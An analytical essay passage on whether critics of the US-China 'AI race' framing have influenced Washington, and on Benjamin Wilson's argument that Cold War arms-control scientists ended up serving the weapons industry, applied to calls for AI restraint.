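The critics have changed very little in Washington. In September 2026, less than three months after the anthology came out, Trump said again that whoever won the AI race "wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Even the Senate's vote against the ban on state laws, the largest setback for race talk, owed more to governors and attorneys general than to scholars. The talks between Trump and Xi followed from the two leaders' own calculations, and nobody has shown that scholars influenced them.

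The critics can fairly answer that most of their work is less than two years old, and that the Cambridge anthology is also meant for governments outside the United States. No one can know how officials would have talked without any criticism. But researchers could look for influence by searching congressional hearings and government strategies for citations of these works, and comparing them with citations of "Situational Awareness" or the 2021 commission's report.

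### The arms controllers

Influence would bring its own risks. In *Strange Stability* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that the American scientists who became famous during the Cold War for trying to control the nuclear arms race ended up serving the arms industry. In the Harvard Gazette article *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says these advisers "wore a progressive face" while they protected existing institutions from more radical change.

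The advisers' main idea was strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first because the other could always strike back. According to Wilson's publisher, they used it to call for constant military research and steady improvements to the American arsenal, even though it sounds like a reason to stop building weapons. Many also worked for the Pentagon or weapons companies, and some opposed missiles in public while supporting funding for them in private.

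Matias (2026), who studies technology and society at Cornell, retells one of Wilson's examples in an essay on the book. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a famous article in *Scientific American* against a proposed missile defence system. Their first draft had supported the system, but the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Later scientists who took the two men as models of independence did not know that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

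Wilson's evidence damages the advisers' reputations but does not refute their argument. Bethe and Garwin said that an attacker could fool the defence with cheap decoys, and this remains a serious problem for missile defence, whoever was paying them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such systems. The advisers may have both protected the arms industry and made the world somewhat safer.

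Matias sees a similar pattern in AI, where technologists claim that only more research on dangerous systems can protect the public. Wilson calls the Cold War version of this a doctrine of "development without deployment". The phrase would also fit a slowdown in which AI companies keep training new models but wait longer to release them. Matias admits that in his own calls for independent testing of AI, he is also asking for money for people like him.

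Most critics of the race framing are further from the industry than Bethe and Garwin were, so Wilson's story better fits company leaders who call for restraint while building the systems. It applies to the critics mainly when they change the description but leave the policy alone. According to the summary of his interview in CNAS's *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021), Scharre denies that there is an arms race but wants the United States to use AI better than its adversaries do. The Pentagon could accept his account without giving up any programme. Unlike the scientists in Wilson's book, he has said so openly.
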